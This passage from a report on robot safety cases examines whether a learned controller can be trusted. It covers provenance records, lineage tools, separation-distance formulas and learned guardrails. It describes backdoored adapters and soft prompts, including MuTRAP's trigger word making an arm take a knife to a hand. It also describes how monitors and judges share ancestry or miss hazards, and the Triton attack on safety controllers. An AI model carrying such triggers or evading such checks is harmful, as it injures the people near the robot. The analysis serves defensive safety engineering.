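When the integrator has made a new quantisation itself, it can run the old and new files on the same recorded images and compare the motions they produce, which is quicker than starting with a repeat of the 3,000-pick acceptance test. Large differences would rule out the new file early. If the differences are small, they could justify repeating fewer picks, though the integrator would then have to claim a weaker bound on the failure rate.

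### How much of this evidence exists today

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. Records on Hugging Face, the largest open hub, are much less complete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models there, of which 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named their training datasets. Some models name no base because their developers trained them from scratch, but any model that names no training datasets has an incomplete record, since every trained model has training data.

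Existing records may be wrong. Aharon and colleagues checked whether 80 randomly chosen public adapters matched their base models and changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. Only 7.5% passed both checks. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% had a mismatched base. One adapter in their main experiments was listed for Llama 3.1, but its developer had trained it on Llama 3. Including it in a merge accounted for almost all of an extra 12-point loss on the mathematics problems.

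Most such mismatches are probably mistakes, but they show that many people publish and use adapters without even checking the label. Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoored adapter could pass both checks, since an attacker can easily fill in the right base model.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared several hubs and found that only Hugging Face actively scanned uploads. Hugging Face checked files for malicious code and leaked passwords, and marked those that passed as "Safe". An integrator could easily mistake that label for evidence of how a robot will move, which the scans did not test.

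These measurements cover language models or whole hubs, so they don't give a separate rate for robot models. An integrator has to look up the records for its own base model and adapter.

### Finding out what a model descends from

A publisher's name may reveal little about where a model's weights came from. Their origin matters because a backdoor can pass from a base model to models built on it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that developers had built 419 other models on 136 that were flagged as vulnerable. Cisco, the networking company, warns that people can fake the documentation on open repositories and remove or change the metadata.

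Cisco has released a free tool that compares models' weights to estimate whether the models are related. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that the tool classified 107 of 111 test pairs correctly. The four errors all involved drastic changes, such as training a much smaller model to imitate a larger one. A supplier could try such changes to hide a model's ancestry.

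*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's ancestry stays detectable after another company retrains and republishes it. The test used NVIDIA's Nemotron family because NVIDIA documents that some of its members descend from Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen models made up 12.0% of Cisco's catalogue but 20.9% of the closest matches to those Nemotron models. A second method, from the company VAIL, compares how models behave when they run. With that method, Qwen models made up 28.1% of the closest matches, against a base rate of 14.9%.

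Both results agree with the documented ancestry, but Chang and colleagues call them evidence rather than proof, because shared data or a shared design can also make models similar. The percentages are averages over groups of models, so they can't establish the ancestry of any single model. The integrator could use an unexpected match as a reason to question a supplier. A lack of matches would be weak evidence that two controllers have independent origins.

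### What an assessor could reasonably ask for

An assessor shouldn't expect the same evidence from a small integrator as from a large model developer. The list below is ordered from evidence any integrator can produce to evidence very few can.

1. **The integrator's own records.** These include the hash of every downloaded and installed file, the exact configuration behind each test, the conversion settings, and a check of the weights each time the arm loads them.
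2. **Verified signatures.** The integrator should show which identity it expected, how it learned that identity, and that the signature covers the settings as well as the weights. If a supplier doesn't sign, the safety case should say so.
3. **Suppliers' disclosures.** Techzine, reporting on Cisco's work, suggests asking vendors for the base model, the training datasets, the method of adaptation and any models whose outputs they trained on. An adapter developer might also share the demonstrations.
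4. **A repeated conversion.** The integrator or an independent laboratory reproduces the installed file from the signed originals.
5. **Protected build records and hardware attestation.** The adapter's developer trains on a service that signs its own records, and the robot's computer proves which software it has loaded.
6. **Attested or independently repeated training of the base model.** This is the strongest evidence about the process, and an assessor should rarely make it a condition for a machine like the factory arm.

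A small integrator can normally produce the first, second and fourth items, as long as the suppliers sign their files. The third and fifth depend on suppliers who may have no contract with the integrator and no reason to respond to its requests. Attestation also has to happen during training, so even a cooperative developer can't add it to a model that is already trained.

The integrator cannot get the base model's complete training data or repeat its training. It also has little way to check the firmware in the arm's computer beyond the manufacturer's own signatures. It does have some choice of supplier, and if two base models handle castings equally well, it should prefer the one with signed files, a named dataset and a developer who answers questions.

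## Whether independent safety functions make the model's integrity unimportant

An integrator who can't find out what a base model contains can try to make the system safe regardless. The fourth premise of the factory arm's safety case is that independent protection would keep the worker safe even from a hostile controller. If that is true, the integrator doesn't need to trust the model, whoever trained it. This is the strongest reply to worries about tampering, and it is correct for some hazards.

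### Stops, separation and force limits

*ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises several protective functions from the standards for robots that work near people. With a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot works until somebody enters its space, then stands still until they leave. Speed and separation monitoring, which the factory arm uses, lets the robot and the person work at the same time. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too gentle to injure anyone.

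The second and third of these both work by capping the robot's speed, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains. For contact, the cap comes from the energy of the impact:

*v*ₘₐₓ = *F*ₘₐₓ / √(*μk*)

Here *F*ₘₐₓ is the largest force the body part can safely take, *k* is its stiffness, and *μ* combines the moving masses of the robot and the body part. For separation, the cap depends on distance. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes similar cells in which the permitted speed falls steadily from normal at the edge of the scanner's outer zone to zero at the edge of its inner zone. A safety controller can enforce either cap without information about why the arm is moving.

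### The Simplex pattern

In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described a more general version of this idea, known as the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the machine in normal use, with a simple controller that engineers can verify as a backup. A decision module tracks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from its current state, and hands over control just before it no longer could. Engineers have to verify the simple controller, the decision module and the switch between controllers, but not the complex controller.

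When an arm approaches a boundary, the simple controller only has to brake. It must take over while the arm is still at least *vT*ᵣ + *v*²/(2*a*) from the boundary, where *v* is the arm's speed, *T*ᵣ is the system's reaction time and *a* is the braking deceleration. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 3.75 metres per second squared, this distance is 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45 metres.

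### The separation distance for the factory arm

People move as well, so the scanner's zones have to be larger than this. The standard formula, as *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives it, is:

*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ

According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 puts the formulas for this distance in a normative annex, which makes them requirements, and links them more explicitly to functional safety. The table gives the distance for the factory arm at full speed and after the safety controller has slowed it.

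| Term | Meaning | Arm at 1.5 m/s | Arm at 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*ₕ | How far the worker walks before the arm has stopped | 0.80 m | 0.29 m |
| *S*ᵣ | How far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 0.15 m | 0.03 m |
| *S*ₛ | How far the arm moves while braking | 0.30 m | 0.01 m |
| *C* | How far the worker can reach beyond the point the scanner detects | 1.10 m | 1.10 m |
| *Z*_d | Error in the worker's measured position | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
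| *Z*ᵣ | Error in the arm's measured position | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| *S*ₚ | Separation distance | 2.50 m | 1.58 m |

The worker approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed that the ISO 13855 standard specifies, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). The arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop from full speed and 0.08 seconds from the lower speed. The other values are illustrative. The allowance *C* is large because a scanner near the floor detects legs, and a hand can reach well ahead of them.

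So the safety controller should begin to slow the arm when someone comes within 2.5 metres and stop it at about 1.6 metres. None of the six terms contains the model's weights. Even if a backdoored adapter commanded the arm to swing at the worker, the arm would still stop in time.

A hostile controller can, however, affect some of the quantities the formula depends on. One is the arm's speed, so the safety controller has to enforce the limit of 1.5 metres per second itself. The limit also shortens throws. Halving the speed of a thrown casting from three metres per second to 1.5 cuts its range from about 1.7 metres to 0.8, and anybody that close would already have caused the arm to stop.

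An arm also takes longer to stop when it is carrying a heavy load at full stretch. In an example calculation in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), weaker braking, 60 milliseconds of extra reaction time and a larger allowance for sensing errors increased the required distance by 0.956 metres, to about 2.86 metres. Weaker braking accounted for 0.70 metres of that. If the integrator measured the factory arm's stopping time with an empty gripper, the 2.5-metre distance may be too short even if nobody has tampered with the model.

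The controller also chooses what the arm picks up. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* includes the tool and any attached parts in the space a stopping robot may sweep through. If the arm picks up a metre-long bar, the bar's end could be a metre closer to the worker than the calculation assumed. The integrator therefore needs to use the longest stopping time for any load the arm can lift, and keep long objects out of the arm's reach.

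### Whether the safety function is really separate

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the parts of a robot that carry out its tasks can't bypass its safety mechanism. It adds that a compromised safety mechanism needs its own security analysis. A 2017 attack at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shows why the assumption needs support.

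The plant relied on Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, to shut it down in an emergency. Attackers took over a workstation that engineers used to program those controllers, then tried to rewrite the controllers' programs with malware now known as Triton. Some controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant, which led investigators to the malware. A physical key switch on the controllers could have blocked the reprogramming, but somebody had left the switch in the position that allows program changes.

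Triton shows that capable attackers do target safety functions, although it didn't involve a robot or a learned model. The attack went through a workstation, and a downloaded model could open a similar route. One of the harmful models that JFrog found on Hugging Face could give an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. If the integrator also used that computer to set the scanner's zones, a single download could compromise both the controller and the scanner meant to protect against it.

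| What the model and the safety function might share | How one attack could defeat both | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A dishonest employee alters the model and the safety firmware | Buy safety components from a company with no part in the model |
| Update channel | A stolen account sends altered files to both | Update the safety controller separately, on site |
| Workstation | A malicious model file takes over the computer that sets the scanner's zones | Use another computer for safety settings, and lock them with a physical key |
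| Sensors | One object or printed pattern misleads both the controller and the detection of people | Detect people with a sensor the model doesn't use |
| Path to the motors | The robot's main computer relays the stop command and could ignore it | Let the safety controller cut motor power directly |

The factory arm does fairly well on this list. Its model, safety controller and scanner come from different companies, and the model uses cameras rather than the scanner. Its weakest point is the integrator, who configures everything and may well do so from one laptop.

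### Harm within the permitted limits

Even a perfectly separate safety function enforces only the limits somebody gave it. A robot could pour boiling water over somebody's hand without exceeding any limit on speed or force. A force limit calculated for a blunt gripper also gives little protection if the gripper is holding a knife.

Researchers call these semantic hazards, because the danger depends on what the objects are and who is nearby as well as on how the robot moves. Nobody could list them all in advance. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, give the examples of handing uncut blueberries to an infant and mixing bleach with ammonia while cleaning a kitchen. They also warn that a robot model can inherit a backdoor from the language model inside it, for example one that suppresses the robot's safety-related behaviour when an instruction contains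 a harmless-looking phrase.

Simulated tests suggest that robot models often break safety limits even when they complete their tasks and no one has tampered with them. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety checks to existing simulated tasks. It counts a run as unsafe if it breaks any of eight kinds of limit that apply to the task, such as using more than 200 newtons of contact force, moving an unrelated object by more than five millimetres, or tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees. The fifteen models that completed over 90% of the LIBERO tabletop tasks still broke a limit in 18% to 28% of runs. In a set of kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of each model's successful runs broke one.

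The percentages are not injury rates, because the simulated scenes contain no people and some of the limits are so strict that exceeding them would rarely hurt anyone, as when the robot pushes a salt shaker six millimetres. But they show that a robot can complete its task while doing things a safety engineer would want to know about. A floor scanner can't detect some of these, such as tilting a cup. The percentages also suggest that an occasional spill caused by a backdoor would be hard to distinguish from the spills of a model that hasn't been tampered with.

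In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested meaning more directly, using pairs of tasks that need almost the same motion. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stove in the hazardous one. They trained several models only on safe tasks and found that as the models improved on these, they also improved on the hazardous versions. On a real Franka arm, one model completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. For handing objects to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, the rates were 89% and 82%.

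Adding demonstrations of refusals to the training data cut completion of the hazardous tasks on the real arm from 39.6% to 0.4%, with no loss on the safe ones. That is a very good result for a model that hasn't been tampered with. However, the refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as the rest of the model's behavior, so anyone who can alter the weights can remove it or make it disappear when a trigger appears. The refusals therefore don't count as an independent safety function.

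### When stopping is dangerous

Braking is a good fallback only if a stopped robot is safe. Tsai and colleagues describe an experiment in which a Franka arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller took the movement of the liquid into account, the arm stopped in 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers another 0.22 metres in the extra 0.14 seconds, so the gentler stop needs a larger protective zone.

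A walking humanoid is a harder case because cutting its power makes it fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* considers a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when somebody crosses it. The time the humanoid needs to stop depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride. If developers trained that policy, the separation distance still depends on a learned model. Each extra second of stopping time adds 1.6 metres to that distance to allow for the person's approach, plus however far the robot walks towards them.

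The proposed design uses sensors and a safety controller suited to the highest performance level, PL e, but its designers do not claim that rating for the whole humanoid. An attacker might also tamper with the balancing policy to make the robot topple onto somebody. The simplest precaution is to keep people further away than the robot is tall, but many humanoids are meant to work closer to people than that.

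The problem is even worse for a robot that supports a person. If a machine helping a patient out of bed lets go, the patient falls, and if it freezes, the patient may be stuck half standing. The fallback has to lower the patient in a controlled way. A damper that slowly lowers the patient when the power fails would do this without software, so it would work whatever the model commanded.

### Trigger words and plan checks

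Some robots use a language model as a task planner, which turns a request into a list of steps for other software to carry out. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) showed how an attacker could plant a backdoor in such a planner without changing the language model. The backdoor was in a soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers that goes in front of each request to adapt the model to a particular job. A robot company might get a soft prompt from somebody else, as it might an adapter.

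One attack altered 10% of the training data to link two trigger words to a harmful plan. Across seven language models, the triggers produced the harmful steps 97.3% to 100% of the time. Without a trigger, accuracy stayed at 99.4% or higher. In a demonstration on a real robot arm, adding the invented word "herical" to a request to serve an apple made the arm take a toy knife to a toy hand.

The choice of triggers affected how easily a tester might discover the attack. When the team used ten triggers like those in earlier research, unrelated words also set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time, so a tester entering random words could well have found it. With ten triggers chosen by the team's own optimisation method, that figure was 2.5%. According to gHale's *AI Robots Fall Prey to Trigger Words* (2026), team member Adnan Siraj Rakin considers the attack practical because many robotics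 companies use models trained by third parties.

Much of the same team also built a defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), in which a second language model judges the plan before the robot carries it out. PROTEA first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the scene. It then goes through the plan one step at a time, updating a record of the scene after each step, and halts if a step looks malicious. The record matters because the danger may be spread over several harmless-looking steps, such as putting medicine in a box and later throwing the box away.

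To test PROTEA, the team wrote 91 harmful behaviours and inserted them into ordinary household plans. They compared PROTEA with showing the judge the whole plan at once. The table gives results for three of the six judges. Recall is the share of harmful plans the judge caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Judge | Whole plan: recall | Whole plan: precision | PROTEA: recall | PROTEA: precision |
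|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

For these three judges, checking step by step mainly produced more false alarms. For example, walking towards a rubbish bin looked suspicious in isolation. PROTEA helped the other three judges much more. Two of them had caught only about half of the harmful plans when they saw the whole plan at once. All six judges are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

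The factory arm couldn't use PROTEA as it stands, because the arm's controller turns images directly into motions and never writes down a plan to check. Adding a written plan wouldn't fully solve this, because a tampered controller could produce a harmless plan and then do something else. Sinha and colleagues list this kind of mismatch between reasoning and action among the risks of generalist robots. A reliable check therefore has to cover the robot's actions as well as its stated plan.

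### Modular guardrails

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which a monitoring layer estimates the risk from the robot's perceptions, plans and commands. A decision gate can then reject a plan, and an action gate can change or block individual movements. Everything the model produces must pass through these checks before it reaches the motors.

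Their main example is a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks into its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop with the pan still in its gripper. In their design, the monitoring layer responds to the danger by defining a zone around the child that the robot must stay out of. The action gate then keeps the pan a metre away, instead of the 0.3 metres needed just to avoid a collision, while the robot finds somewhere to put it down.

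This is a sensible way to divide the work, because the action gate can enforce a zone without information about why the zone exists. But the pan and the child still have to be recognised, and at present another learned model usually does this.

### Whether a learned guardrail brings the problem back

The guardrail has at least part of the same problem as the controller. PROTEA assumes that its judge is "a trusted LLM", but the integrator couldn't support that kind of assumption for the base model. The guardrail has its own developers, training data and download page, and clean tests provide as little evidence about its hidden behaviour as they do about the controller's.

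The two models may also be related. Kim and colleagues want a guardrail to share no parameters or training objectives with the model it checks, and as little training data as possible, but admit that this is hard to ensure when developers draw on the same sources. In *HazardArena*, for example, Chen and colleagues tried using a separate model from Alibaba's Qwen family to judge whether a task was safe, but NORA, one of the four controllers in their study, is also built on a Qwen model. A backdoor planted early enough in that family could affect both the judge and NORA.

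Even an untampered judge can miss hazards. The larger Qwen judge recognised every electrical and fire hazard but none of the property hazards, such as throwing away a ring. On average, it caught 77% of hazardous tasks and wrongly blocked 10% of safe ones. An attacker who knows which kinds of hazard a judge misses can choose a harm of that kind.

The problem becomes more serious if a learned model replaces the conventional safety function. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which neural networks detect people in camera images and trigger a stop. The system aims for PL d and runs on two identical computers, so that if one fails, the other still protects the worker. This works well against a broken chip, but if both computers run the same detection model, and somebody has trained it to ignore anyone in an orange vest, both will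 miss the same person.

A learned guardrail can still be worth having if it can only slow or stop the robot and the fixed safety functions stay in place beneath it. A tampered guardrail could then miss a hazard or cause pointless stops, but it couldn't command a dangerous movement or switch off the scanner. If the robot is safe when stopped, the worker would be no worse off than without the guardrail. This no longer holds if the guardrail can rewrite movements, because it is then a second controller that somebody could have altered.

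Designers can often avoid the need for a learned guardrail by changing the equipment. A lid on the cup, a water heater that stops at 45 °C or a locked knife drawer works regardless of what any model detects.

### Where the reply succeeds

| Robot and hazard | Can fixed safety functions cope with a hostile model? |
|---|---|
| Arm behind a fence, hitting somebody | Yes, if opening the gate stops the arm and the fence holds whatever it throws |
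| Factory arm, hitting the worker | Yes, with an enforced speed limit and worst-case stopping times |
| Factory arm, dropping a casting on the worker's hand | Only with a separate interlock on the gripper |
| Home robot, scalding somebody with a drink | Not through limits on speed or force, but lids and cooler drinks would help |
| Home robot, handing a knife to a child | Only if the robot can't get at the knives |
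| Humanoid, falling on somebody | Only if people stay out of falling distance |
| Robot supporting a patient, dropping them | Only if a mechanical fallback lowers the patient safely |

The reply succeeds when engineers can express the harm as a distance, speed or force, and when a stopped robot is harmless. For the factory arm, it succeeds for collisions, which are probably the main danger to the worker. It fails for the gripper, which the learned controller can still open after a protective stop. If the worker reaches under the stopped arm to clear a jam, a hostile adapter could drop a casting on their hand.

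Independent safety functions work best on the robots that least need a general-purpose model. A fixed arm that moves castings has a short list of hazards, and engineers can design a physical limit for most of them. People want generalist robots to handle hot drinks, knives and patients without an engineer preparing for each task. A safety scanner can't tell whether the person reaching for a knife is a cook or a toddler, so the model's integrity still matters a great deal for those robots.
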